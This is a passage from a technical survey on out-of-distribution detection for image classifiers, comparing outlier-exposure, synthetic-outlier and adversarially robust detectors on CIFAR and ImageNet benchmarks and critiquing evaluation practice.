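DROCC's test inputs are near-OOD only in a loose sense, since photos of ships and cats share a style but the objects hardly look alike. The average for Adversarial Outlier Exposure covers two near sets and six far ones, so it can rise even if detection on the near sets doesn't improve.

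The papers that tested on near-OOD sets found small gains. BOOD lowered the average FPR95 on these sets by about 2 points and SynOOD by 3. GCOS did worse than Gaussian outliers on both CIFAR pairs, and RODEO's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was lower than what other papers report for plain MSP.

### How OpenOOD separates near from far

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) defined fixed test sets for four ID datasets. For the two CIFAR datasets, they sorted images by content, so the near-OOD images show particular objects, such as bottles or apples, as CIFAR images do. They also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlap with CIFAR.

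This rule does not work for ImageNet, whose thousand classes are so varied that almost any photograph resembles one of them, so Zhang and colleagues sort its test sets by difficulty. They ran detectors published up to 2023 on each set and put the two hardest, SSB-hard and NINCO, in the near group. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 other categories of a larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. Detectors score low on these sets partly because the sets were selected for being hard, so the low scores are poor evidence that resemblance makes an outlier hard to detect.

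The OpenOOD benchmark specifies which outliers a method may train on. For CIFAR, they come from 597 ImageNet classes. For ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they come from the other 800 classes. Neither set of training outliers shares a class with the test outliers. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training and test outliers did share classes, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. A separate group of outlier classes is used only for tuning. The benchmark provides no training outliers for the full ImageNet, so Outlier Exposure (OE) has no official result on it.

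### The near-OOD numbers

Three recent papers follow this protocol. *RankOOD* (2026) lists results for 35 earlier detectors beside its own, which trains a classifier to rank all the classes in a fixed order for each predicted class. ID images tend to follow that order, while outliers tend not to. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) reran several methods that train on artificial outliers, and *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested outliers made by mixing ID features. The table gives the AUROC (%) for each ID dataset, averaged over the two near-OOD sets.

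| Detector | Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 88.03 | 80.27 | 83.34 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | None | 90.64 | 80.18 | 81.57 |
| LogitNorm | None | 92.33 | 78.47 | 82.66 |
| RankOOD | None | 90.21 | 80.67 | 85.30 |
| VOS, MSP score | Random features | 87.62 | 80.25 | 81.55 |
| NPOS, nearest-neighbour score | Random features | 91.38 | 79.02 | – |
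| GEODE, MSP score | Shuffled features | 90.30 | 81.85 | 82.28 |
| BootOOD, best score for each dataset | Mixed features | 92.40 | 83.09 | 84.16 |
| MixOE | Real images blended with ID images | 88.73 | 80.95 | 82.62 |
| OE | Real images | 94.82 | 88.30 | 84.84 |

OE was well ahead on both CIFAR datasets. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 30.73%, against 54.80% for MSP. On ImageNet-200 it beat MSP by only 1.5 points, and RankOOD did slightly better than OE without training on outliers. VOS, which reduced errors on far-OOD sets, was no better than MSP on any of the three datasets.

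None of these comparisons include BOOD, DivOE or Adversarial Outlier Exposure. The closest substitute is DAL, which also perturbs known outliers. In Wan and colleagues' retest, DAL had a lower near-OOD AUROC than plain OE on both CIFAR datasets.

Abrahao also split the CIFAR-100 average into its two halves, which makes OE's results look considerably different. The figures are AUROC percentages computed with the MSP score.

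| Training | CIFAR-10 as OOD | Tiny ImageNet as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ID data only | 77.56 | 80.86 |
| OE with ImageNet outliers | 77.38 | 99.92 |
| OE with Places365 outliers | 75.05 | 95.20 |
| GEODE | 78.45 | 82.41 |

All of OE's gain came from Tiny ImageNet. The training outliers and the Tiny ImageNet test images show different classes, but both come from ImageNet, and the network evidently learned to recognise something they have in common. On CIFAR-10, OE did no better than ordinary training. Salehi and colleagues found almost the same in 2021, when OE improved detection of CIFAR-10 by 0.29 points.

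(The two OE figures average 88.65%, close to the 88.30% in the earlier table, although Abrahao gives the average as 87.09%.)

The score on Tiny ImageNet was still 95.20% when scenes from Places365 replaced the ImageNet outliers. Scenes have little in common with Tiny ImageNet's objects, so the network may have learned to detect traces of how the images were shrunk to 32×32 pixels. Such traces can't help tell CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart, because both come from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. This pair is therefore the more informative half of the benchmark, and OE did not improve detection on it.

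### BootOOD's alternative to an outlier set

Wang and colleagues argue that an outlier dataset cannot cover all the inputs a detector will receive in use, and that the mismatch is worst when the ID classes are fine-grained. A bird species classifier, for example, will receive images of species outside its classes, but a general collection of photographs may contain few of them. They add that making one classifier handle a wide range of outliers as well as its own classes can reduce its accuracy. OE's failure on CIFAR-10 fits the argument about mismatch well.

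BootOOD makes its outliers from ID features alone. It relies on neural collapse, a regularity that appears late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the class means end up equally far from the overall centre and at equal angles to one another. Step 1 below is the first phase of training, and steps 2 to 4 together make up the second:

1. Train an ordinary classifier until the features have collapsed, which took about 70 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100. Record the centre of all ID features and their typical distance from it.
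2. Pick two features $h_i$ and $h_j$ from different classes and mix them: $h_{\text{ood}} = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda)h_j$, with a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
3. Assign the mixture to one of several shells inside the typical ID distance, and train the network to place it there. A small extra output, which predicts the shell, helps with this and disappears after training.
4. Penalise mixtures that point in the same direction as any class's weights, while the classifier goes on learning from the ID images.

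Mixing shortens features by itself. If the class means lie at distance $m$ from the centre and there are $C$ classes, a mixture of two means lies at a squared distance of

$$m^2\Big[1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\Big(1+\frac{1}{C-1}\Big)\Big].$$

With ten classes, an equal mixture lies at $0.67m$, and a mixture that is 90% cat lies at $0.89m$. With a hundred classes, the equal mixture lies at about $0.70m$. Unlike DROCC or BOOD, the method finds its outliers without a gradient search.

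In tests on CIFAR-100 that removed one component at a time, AUROC over near and far sets fell most without the loss on distances, by 4.2 points. It fell by 2.6 points without the first phase and by 0.7 points without the penalty on direction.

The construction assumes that near-OOD images fall between classes. Some probably do, but a pickup truck has every feature of a truck and doesn't resemble any mixture of trucks with cats or ships. It may lie very close to the "truck" mean, and almost as far from the centre as that mean.

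BootOOD's results also depend on the choice of score. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used the length of the feature vector, which gave an AUROC of 92.40%. The same score gave 43.09% on CIFAR-100, worse than chance, so they used the entropy of the class probabilities there and MSP on ImageNet-200. They write that they chose the scores using only ID validation images, but AUROC requires outliers, so it is unclear how they could tell from ID images which score is best. With MSP on all three datasets, BootOOD reached 89.17%, 82.31% and 84.16%, which is 1.1, 2.0 and 0.8 points above plain MSP.

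Wang and colleagues also report that BootOOD beat every method with real outliers on CIFAR-100, including OE. BootOOD's score of 83.09% is well below the 88.30% for OE in *RankOOD*, so their own OE run must have scored much lower. The claim may still hold for CIFAR-10, the comparison that matters, because OE's advantage comes entirely from Tiny ImageNet, but confirming this would require a separate CIFAR-10 result.

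### GEODE's shuffled features

GEODE makes its outliers even more simply, by shuffling each coordinate of the image features separately across a batch. An artificial feature vector may get its first value from a cat, its second from a ship and its third from a frog, so each value is ordinary but the combination belongs to no class.

Training then shortens these features by different amounts. If $s$ is the cosine between a shuffled feature $h$ and the nearest class mean, and $r$ is the average length of ID features, the loss is

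$$\big(\|h\| - t\big)^2, \qquad t = s^2 \alpha r.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $r = 6$, a feature with a cosine of 0.9 has a target length of 0.97, and one with a cosine of 0.1 has a target length of 0.012. These targets are meant to let features close to a class keep some of their length, because detectors that measure distances between features need that structure.

The shuffled features start far from the ID data. In a CIFAR-10 network, their average cosine similarity to the nearest class mean was 0.096, compared with 0.719 for real near-OOD images and 0.714 for the ImageNet outliers that OE uses. GEODE is therefore a useful comparison for boundary outliers, because it uses no adversarial gradient and doesn't start close to the boundary.

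Training on adversarial examples near the in-distribution boundary raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.03% to 90.30% with MSP and from 87.58% to 92.30% with energy. On ImageNet-200, it lowered near-OOD AUROC with MSP from 83.34% to 82.28%. Abrahao attributes the drop to weaker neural collapse with 200 classes.

On CIFAR-100, most of GEODE's apparent gain disappears when training time is equal. GEODE reached 81.85% after 400 epochs. Ordinary training reached 80.25% after 100 epochs, which would suggest a gain of 1.6 points, but it reached 81.69% after 400. The remaining difference of 0.16 points is about the size of the variation between runs. Abrahao states that GEODE outperforms ordinary training at every matched number of epochs, but in the paper's tables GEODE reaches 80.43% after 200 epochs and ordinary training reaches 81.15%.

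Another experiment in *GEODE* addresses whether outliers need to be near. Abrahao divided OE's training outliers for CIFAR-10 by their cosine similarity to the nearest class mean and trained on each group separately.

| Outliers used | Number | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.03 | 48.18 |
| Cosine 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,289 | 88.82 | 38.83 |
| Cosine 0.7 to 0.85 | 15,526 | 93.99 | 23.96 |
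| Cosine above 0.85 | 13,035 | 94.45 | 20.36 |
| All | 29,850 | 94.14 | 19.65 |

Abrahao concludes that OE works by adjusting the boundary rather than by covering the space of possible outliers. The closest group matched the full set with less than half the images. But the middle group came within half a point of that result, and the only group that did badly had a tenth as many images as the others, a confound the paper acknowledges. The safer reading is that moderately close real outliers are enough on CIFAR-10 and the most distant ones add little.

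### Learning the style of a dataset

OE's 99.92% on Tiny ImageNet is an example of a wider problem. ID images usually come from one dataset and outliers from another, and datasets differ in sharpness, colour, framing and compression as well as in what they show. A network can score well by learning these differences, without learning anything about unfamiliar classes.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn that such a detector may fail on images from a source it has never seen. They use a benchmark that re-sorts the test images by what they show. A truck in Tiny ImageNet counts as in-distribution (ID) for a CIFAR-10 classifier, so a detector that rejects every image that looks like Tiny ImageNet wrongly rejects the truck. The training outliers are also unsorted and include some images of ID classes.

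Across six test sets, OE had an FPR95 of 50.53% and an AUROC of 88.93% on the CIFAR-10 version of this benchmark. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 did better, with an FPR95 of 46.03% and an AUROC of 92.89%. The paper's own method sorts the unlabelled images by energy before using them. It adds those that look more typical than 90% of the labelled images to the ID data, uses those below the 30th percentile as outliers, and discards the rest. This lowered the FPR95 to 13.06%, compared with 20.49% when no images were discarded.

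These results do not isolate the effect of style. Wrong labels also hurt OE here, because it learned to reject the trucks in the mixture. Tiny ImageNet supplied both the training mixture and one of the six test sets, so the improved method may have gained from the same overlap that helped OE on CIFAR-100.

A more direct check is to change the style of ID images and see whether the detector still accepts them. Zhang and colleagues call this test full-spectrum detection. They add altered ID images, such as blurred pictures of dogs, to the ID side, and every detector they tried performed much worse than on the standard test. The check matters particularly for methods like DROCC, which may reject ID pictures taken with a poor camera.

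### Searching for the outliers a test set lacks

A fixed test set can also make a detector look better than it is by leaving out the outliers it would get wrong. In 2022, at least seven detectors had an AUROC above 99% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which made them impossible to rank on that test. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) searched for variations of the test images that each detector would most confidently accept as in-distribution.

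The search varies images in three ways. The first rotates, shifts, resizes and slants an image, the second changes its brightness, contrast and colours, and the third uses a GAN trained on the test outliers to generate new house numbers. Each method has a small number of settings (64 for the GAN) that determine the image, and the search changes them at random. It always keeps a change that makes the image look more ID to the detector, and sometimes keeps one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. After 2,000 steps it returns the most ID-like image it found. It uses only the detector's score, not gradients.

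The table gives AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-10 against 5,000 house numbers found in this way.

| Detector | Unaltered | Rotated, shifted or slanted | Recoloured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEDA (plain noise as outliers) | 98.7 | 63.6 | 91.2 | 43.5 |
| ACET (adversarial noise) | 96.6 | 75.3 | 86.8 | 42.5 |
| OE | 99.7 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
| ATOM | 99.6 | 90.8 | 97.4 | 61.6 |
| CSI (no outliers) | 99.8 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |

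The search found images of house numbers that OE scored as more typical than about 82% of real CIFAR-10 test images. It also found some that CEDA scored as more typical than all 10,000 test images.

ATOM, which selects hard outliers and perturbs half of them, withstood rotation and slanting much better than OE did, but the two performed equally on generated house numbers. Training on boundary outliers thus protected against some natural variations but not others, although ATOM and OE differ in more than the outliers they use. CSI did best on house numbers, probably because its training already uses similar transformations. It did not keep this advantage on near-OOD data, where *RankOOD* lists it at 71.45% for CIFAR-100, nine points below MSP.

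These are worst cases, so they give little evidence of how often such images occur. Yoon and colleagues also searched only among house numbers and celebrity faces, both far from CIFAR-10. The same search among CIFAR-100 vehicles would be a stricter test of a detector meant to detect pickup trucks. Researchers would have to repeat the search for each detector, because detectors of different kinds, such as OE and CSI, usually caught each other's worst cases.

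### What a fair test would hold constant

Many of the reported near-OOD gains are between one and three points, and ordinary choices such as the backbone and the length of training can produce differences of that size. In Abrahao's tests, after 200 epochs of ordinary training, MSP's near-OOD AUROC was higher with a WRN-28-10 than with the smaller ResNet-18, by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 points on CIFAR-100. Training the ResNet-18 for 400 epochs instead of 100 added 1.4 points on CIFAR-100. RankOOD trained for 300 to 500 epochs, while OpenOOD's default for the CIFAR datasets is 100.

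Reruns of the same method can give very different results. MixOE scores 88.73% on CIFAR-10 in *RankOOD* and 95.55% in Abrahao's rerun, so a new method could lose to MixOE or beat it by several points depending on which figure it is compared with. Every method in a comparison should start from the same trained network and receive the same number of further updates, and each should be run several times.

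Comparisons should also match the number of outliers. If a method adds 10,000 perturbed copies to 10,000 real outliers, it should be compared with outlier exposure trained on 20,000 real outliers, with the same total weight on outliers in the loss. Otherwise, a gain may come from training on more outliers rather than from the perturbations. Methods that use only in-distribution data should be compared with one another under equal training, and a separate comparison can measure the effect of adding real outliers.

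A random-noise control shows whether the gradient matters. In Adversarial Outlier Exposure, noise alone produced most of the AUROC gain, but the noise was larger than the adversarial step. For FGSM, adding or subtracting $\varepsilon$ at random for each pixel gives a random change with the same length and the same largest pixel change as the adversarial one, so only the direction differs. For PGD or a search in feature space, the control should rescale each random change to the length of the adversarial change it replaces.

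Comparisons should use the same detection score for every method, or report results with all the common scores, because the choice of score can determine whether a method appears to help. On CIFAR-10, OE raised near-OOD AUROC by almost seven points with MSP but lowered it from 90.64% to 88.93% with the nearest-neighbour score. Any tuning should use OpenOOD's separate validation outliers, and the results for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet should appear separately so that a near-perfect result on one cannot hide a lack of progress on the other.

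## Resistance to attack, accuracy and computing cost

An attacker can change an image's pixels until the detector makes a mistake. In Chen and colleagues' examples, a small perturbation can make the detector accept a mailbox, which the classifier then labels a stop sign, or reject a real stop sign. Unaltered images of pickup trucks also fool a detector.

Researchers use PGD both to make training outliers harder and to imitate an attacker. However, detecting pickup trucks requires features that separate them from other trucks, whereas resisting an attack requires an OOD score that barely changes when every pixel changes slightly. A detector that gave every image the same score would be immune to attack, but its AUROC would be 50%, no better than chance. By contrast, when Mirzaei and Mathis tested ATOM with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, its AUROC fell from 94.2% on unaltered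 images to 1.6% under attack.

### Strong near-OOD detectors under attack

By 2022, large pretrained networks had nearly solved one of the standard near-OOD tests. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) used a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 to detect CIFAR-10 images. With the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class as the score, its AUROC was 97.98%, slightly above the human AUROC of about 96%. Fort then altered 128 CIFAR-10 images with up to 30 small FGSM steps to make them look ID. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

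| Score | Unaltered | Pixels changed by at most 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.28 | 27.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11 | 71.84 |
| CLIP with class names | 94.68 | below 10 |

An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually scored the altered airplanes and frogs as more typical of CIFAR-100 than real CIFAR-100 images. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the ID data, resisted the attacks best. Averaging the scores of several detectors also helped.

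The transformer takes images of 384×384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the CIFAR images and perturbed the enlarged versions, which gave the attacker 144 times as many values to change. Fort also found that detectors working at lower resolution were harder to fool. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with those for attacks on 32×32 images. However, attacks within the same limit of one grey level can also defeat ordinary detectors at 32×32.

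### ALOE

ALOE, which Chen and colleagues released in 2020 and published in 2022, is the usual reference method for resisting attacks in both directions. It perturbs ID images and outliers in the worst direction but keeps their true labels:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^K \log p_i(x'+\delta)\Big].$$

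This is the outlier exposure loss with a search for an adversarial perturbation inside each term. Perturbing an image doesn't change its training target, so a stop sign keeps its class label and a mailbox keeps the uniform target. The search uses PGD, with only two steps at the default limit of 1/255, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

Chen and colleagues also tried two reduced versions. ADV perturbs the ID images and uses no outliers. AOE perturbs the ID images and adds unperturbed outliers. It is a different method from Adversarial Outlier Exposure, which perturbs the outliers instead.

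The table gives the average AUROC in per cent over six far-OOD test sets, with the MSP score. The attack used ten PGD steps to perturb both ID and OOD images by at most 1/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 10.34 | 71.89 | 2.39 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.54 | 25.13 | 87.73 | 2.94 |
| ADV | 87.23 | 66.73 | 71.77 | 41.34 |
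| ID images perturbed, ordinary outliers | 97.76 | 78.39 | 84.57 | 53.80 |
| ALOE | 98.34 | 91.26 | 83.72 | 61.20 |

On CIFAR-10, ALOE scored 66 points higher than outlier exposure under attack and only 0.2 points lower on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, it scored 58 points higher under attack and four points lower on unaltered images. ALOE still performed poorly under attack, accepting 54% of the attacked outliers on CIFAR-10 and 92% on CIFAR-100 at the 95% threshold. All these figures come from single training runs.

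None of the six test sets is near-OOD for CIFAR. Mirzaei and Mathis retested ALOE with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. Its AUROC was 78.8% on unaltered images and 16.1% under a thousand-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255. With the datasets swapped, it was 43.6% and 1.3%. VOS, which has no defence against attacks, did much better on unaltered images, with 87.9% in the first test and 71.3% in the second. ALOE's protection against changes of one grey level evidently gave it no advantage in recognising new classes.

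### Training on unaltered images as well

ALOE's loss contains no unaltered images at all, which may explain some of what it loses on them. TRADES, an earlier method for protecting classifiers, keeps the two aims apart:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\Big[-\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

One term trains the network to predict the class label from the unaltered image, and another penalises any change in the output when the image is perturbed. The weight $\beta$ lets the user trade accuracy for stability. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) adapted this idea to detection, with attacks on both ID images and outliers. It also added a term from another classifier defence, which doubles each perturbation, to $x+2\delta$, and trains on the label that an ordinary network gives to $x+\delta$. This discourages the network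 from keeping its output constant much beyond the perturbation limit.

Across the OpenOOD datasets, HALO's average AUROC on unaltered images was 3.15 points higher than the next best method's. Its lead was 8.99 points when the attack targeted ID images, 6.79 when it targeted outliers and 5.44 when it targeted both. So some of the conflict between accuracy and resistance to attack comes from how ALOE trains, and a better loss can reduce it.

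### AROS

AROS, the 2024 method of Mirzaei and Mathis, has the best published results under attack on the near-OOD CIFAR pairs discussed here. Its protection comes from the layers before and after the step that makes the artificial outliers:

1. Train a classifier on ID images that ten PGD steps have perturbed, then discard its last layer and keep its features.
2. Sample unlikely features as artificial outliers, as described earlier.
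3. Send each feature $z$ through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer in which $z$ changes continuously according to $dz/dt = h(z)$. Training makes the ID features and the outliers settle at stable points.
4. Separate the settled features with a two-output layer whose weight vectors are at right angles, which keeps the resting points of the two groups apart. The probability of the outlier output is the OOD score.

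The equation $dz/dt = -z$ shows what stability means here. If a perturbation displaces $z$ from 0 to 0.5, the displacement shrinks by a factor of $e^{-t}$ and is down to 0.025 at $t=3$. In many dimensions the same thing happens near a resting point if the matrix of derivatives of $h$ has negative diagonal entries that outweigh the other entries in their rows, and the loss is meant to produce such a matrix. (One term in the printed loss would reward positive diagonal entries instead, probably because of a misprinted sign.)

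The guarantee is local, so it helps only if the attack has not already moved the feature too far, which is why the first step matters. The table gives AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 when Mirzaei and Mathis removed one component at a time.

| Version | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.2 | 80.1 |
| Ordinary classification loss instead of the stability loss | 81.4 | 17.6 |
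| No adversarial training of the features | 90.1 | 56.7 |
| No right-angle constraint | 85.6 | 67.3 |
| Random noise instead of boundary outliers | 85.3 | 76.5 |

The boundary outliers add about three points with or without an attack, while the stability loss adds 62 points under attack. Adversarial training of the features adds 23 points under attack but lowers the score on unaltered images by two points.

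### Smoothing the score

A detector can also gain some resistance without retraining. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) presented one such method with a certificate, a guarantee that holds for every perturbation up to a given Euclidean length.

ROSS, the 2026 method of Stoica and colleagues, offers no certificate but is simple. It makes 25 copies of each input, adds different Gaussian noise to each and computes an existing score for every copy. In the main experiments this is GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities, with high values for ID images. ROSS takes the median $S_{\text{med}}$ of the 25 scores and their typical distance $\sigma_{\text{med}}$ from it. If the median exceeds the value $S_{95}$ that 95% of ID images exceed, the final score is

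$$S_{95} + (S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\Big(1 + \frac{0.05}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\Big),$$

and otherwise it is the median itself. With $S_{95} = 0.6$ and a median of 0.8, an image whose scores typically vary by 0.01 ends at 1.8, and one whose scores vary by 0.1 ends at 0.9. The formula rewards stability because scores tend to vary more around OOD images.

The amount of noise affects the trade-off between detection on unaltered images and resistance to attack. With a standard deviation of 0.025, ROSS had an AUROC of 91.15% on unaltered images and 18.94% when an attacker changed the OOD images by up to 8/255. At 0.1, the figures were 84.72% and 54.32%. More noise does not always give more protection, since both figures fell at 0.25, to 58.84% and 50.46%.

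The next table compares the methods' AUROC, in per cent, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Detector | OOD test images | Images attacked | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | CIFAR-100 | ID and OOD | 87.9 | 4.2 |
| ALOE | CIFAR-100 | ID and OOD | 78.8 | 16.1 |
| AROS | CIFAR-100 | ID and OOD | 88.2 | 80.1 |
| ROSS with GEN | Average of six sets | ID only | 84.72 | 56.85 |
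| ROSS with GEN | Average of six sets | OOD only | 84.72 | 54.32 |

AROS scored much higher than ROSS despite facing the harder attack, which moved both groups of images towards each other and so in effect doubled the attacker's limit. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, ROSS fell to about 44% under either attack, while AROS scored 67.0% against attacked CIFAR-10 images.

Both results need further checks. The main attacks on ROSS used the gradient of the underlying GEN score, not of ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack on ROSS that averages gradients over the noise. It was weaker, but they report it only for a limit of 4/255 and five noisy copies. AROS withstood two further automated attacks, with an AUROC of at least 76.4% on CIFAR-10, but its inventors ran these tests themselves. The AROS paper's comparison table also lists identical figures for ALOE on two sets of scenes whether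 the ID data are CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which is probably a copying error. A test of AROS by an outside group, with attacks written for its differential equation, would be more informative than another comparison with older methods.

### Whether robust training weakens detection

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, warned that adversarial training makes a classifier worse at detecting ordinary outliers. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by up to 8/255 and combined the network with several detectors. The table gives the FPR95 of outlier exposure, in per cent, on three sets of photographs.

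| OOD images | Ordinary training, unaltered | Adversarial training, unaltered | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC12 | 23.4 | 68.7 | 99.5 | 62.0 |
| ImageNet | 31.1 | 68.6 | 100.0 | 65.6 |
| Internet photos | 24.6 | 57.6 | 99.8 | 55.2 |

Adversarial training more than doubled the errors on unaltered photographs. Its benefit under attack is smaller than it appears in the table, because the attacked images in the last column fooled the detector less often than the unaltered ones. An attacker can leave an image unaltered, so the worst-case error rate for VOC12 is at least 68.7%. Song and colleagues' attack also tried to force a particular class label, which probably made it less effective against the detector.

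Later tests mostly support the warning, though with smaller losses. Mirzaei and Mathis found that adversarially training a classifier lowered MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 87.9% to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.4% to 67.2% on CIFAR-100. However, the AUROC of one of the three scores they tried improved on CIFAR-100, from 77.6% to 80.0%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture. The adversarially trained classifiers were less accurate than the standard one, and in that accuracy range detection tended to get worse as accuracy fell.

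The harm seems to come mainly from perturbing the ID images. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, perturbing the ID images lowered outlier exposure's AUROC on unaltered data by 3.2 points, and perturbing the outliers as well lowered it by another 0.9. On CIFAR-10, perturbing the outliers as well recovered most of the AUROC lost by perturbing the ID images. Botschen and colleagues also found that perturbing ID images hurt detection, so Adversarial Outlier Exposure does not perturb them.

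Training on adversarial examples near the in-distribution boundary made attacks on outliers less effective. Under one-step attacks, detectors trained this way always stayed well above chance, while ordinary outlier exposure fell below 50% on some datasets when pixels could change by more than 0.75. Training also uses one-step perturbations, so a PGD attack would be a stricter test. The method does not protect against attacks that make the detector reject an in-distribution input, such as a stop sign.

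### Accuracy on the known classes

Training on perturbed outliers reduces classification accuracy only slightly. With Adversarial Outlier Exposure, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100. Training on outliers with random noise instead gave 75.0% on CIFAR-100, so the gradient itself accounts for only a small part of the drop. The largest drop at any step size up to 1 was 0.35 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 points on CIFAR-100.

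ALOE reduces classification accuracy more when there are many classes. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 94.08% to 93.89% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.26% to 71.62% on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure alone gave 74.45% on CIFAR-100 and ADV gave 70.58%, which again suggests that the perturbed ID images are the main cause. But when an attacker targeted the classifier, a network trained with ALOE still labelled 56% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 7% for ordinary training.

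### False alarms on rare inputs

Classification accuracy does not measure how often a detector wrongly rejects ID images. Training on boundary outliers makes these errors more likely for images at the edge of the ID data, such as an old-fashioned truck or a truck seen from above.

The one-dimensional example from earlier can show the effect. Suppose typical ID images follow $N(0,1)$ and one ID image in a thousand belongs to a rare group that follows $N(2,1)$. The training outliers follow $N(m,1)$ and have a total weight of $w$ in the loss, against 1 for the ID data. The rare images are too few to influence training much, so the detector rejects inputs for which $w\,e^{mx-m^2/2}$ exceeds 1. The threshold is therefore

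$$x = \frac{m}{2} - \frac{\ln w}{m}.$$

| Distance of outliers, $m$ | Weight, $w$ | Threshold | False alarms, typical images | False alarms, rare images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 6 | 5 | 2.73 | 0.3% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 1.60 | 5.5% | 66% |

Moving the outliers nearer to the in-distribution data or giving them a larger weight raises the number of false alarms, and the increase is far greater for rare images. The outliers move nearer with a smaller radius $r$ in DROCC, and with a larger $\varepsilon$ in methods that pull outliers inwards, at least until the step overshoots.

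FPR95 does not reveal the problem. If an engineer resets the threshold to accept 95% of ID images, the threshold becomes about 1.645 in all four cases, and the detector rejects 64% of the rare group while still meeting the 95% target. In a deep network, the weight and the distance can still matter after the reset because they also affect the features.

Direct measurements on rare images seem to be lacking, but Krumpl and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They separated the ID images that each classifier labelled correctly from those it mislabelled. MSP had an AUROC of 90.72% with the correctly labelled images as the ID set and 67.70% with the mislabelled ones. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, had 89.67% and 89.66%. Rare images are probably more common among the mislabelled ones, so a detector that relies on confidence is likely to reject more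 of them. The choice of score may therefore matter as much as the training outliers.

Poor image quality is another source of unusual but valid inputs. Mirzaei and Mathis applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and sensor noise, to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The average AUROC fell from 88.2% to 81.8% for AROS and from 87.9% to 72.5% for VOS. Resistance to attack may therefore also help detectors handle poor image quality. However, the OOD images had the same corruption as the ID images, so the test does not measure how many blurred ID images a detector would reject if its threshold were set on sharp ones.

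### Computing cost

Each gradient step on an image takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update on the perturbed image takes another pair. An outlier perturbed in one step therefore takes two pairs of passes instead of one, and an outlier perturbed in ten steps takes eleven. The table shows the effect on a batch with equal numbers of ID images and outliers.

| Training | Passes relative to plain outlier exposure |
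|---|---|
| One step on every outlier | 1.5 |
| Five steps on half of the outliers (DivOE's default) | 2.25 |
| Ten steps on every outlier | 6 |
| Two steps on every image (ALOE at 1/255) | 3 |
| Ten steps on every image | 11 |

These ratios somewhat overstate the computing time because the search doesn't compute gradients for the weights. The total also depends on the length of training. If each of the ten fine-tuning epochs in Adversarial Outlier Exposure used all of the roughly 10,000 outliers once, the perturbations added 100,000 pairs of forward and backward passes, about 2% of the number needed to train a CIFAR classifier for a hundred epochs.

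Generating outliers with a diffusion model takes far more computation than making them with gradient perturbations. BOOD generates 100,000 images, which takes five million forward passes at 50 denoising steps per image, a common setting. Training a CIFAR classifier for a hundred epochs takes as many passes, but Stable Diffusion's denoising network has roughly 80 times as many weights as a ResNet-18 and works on much larger images. However, researchers can reuse the generated images for other networks, whereas they must recompute gradient perturbations as the network changes.

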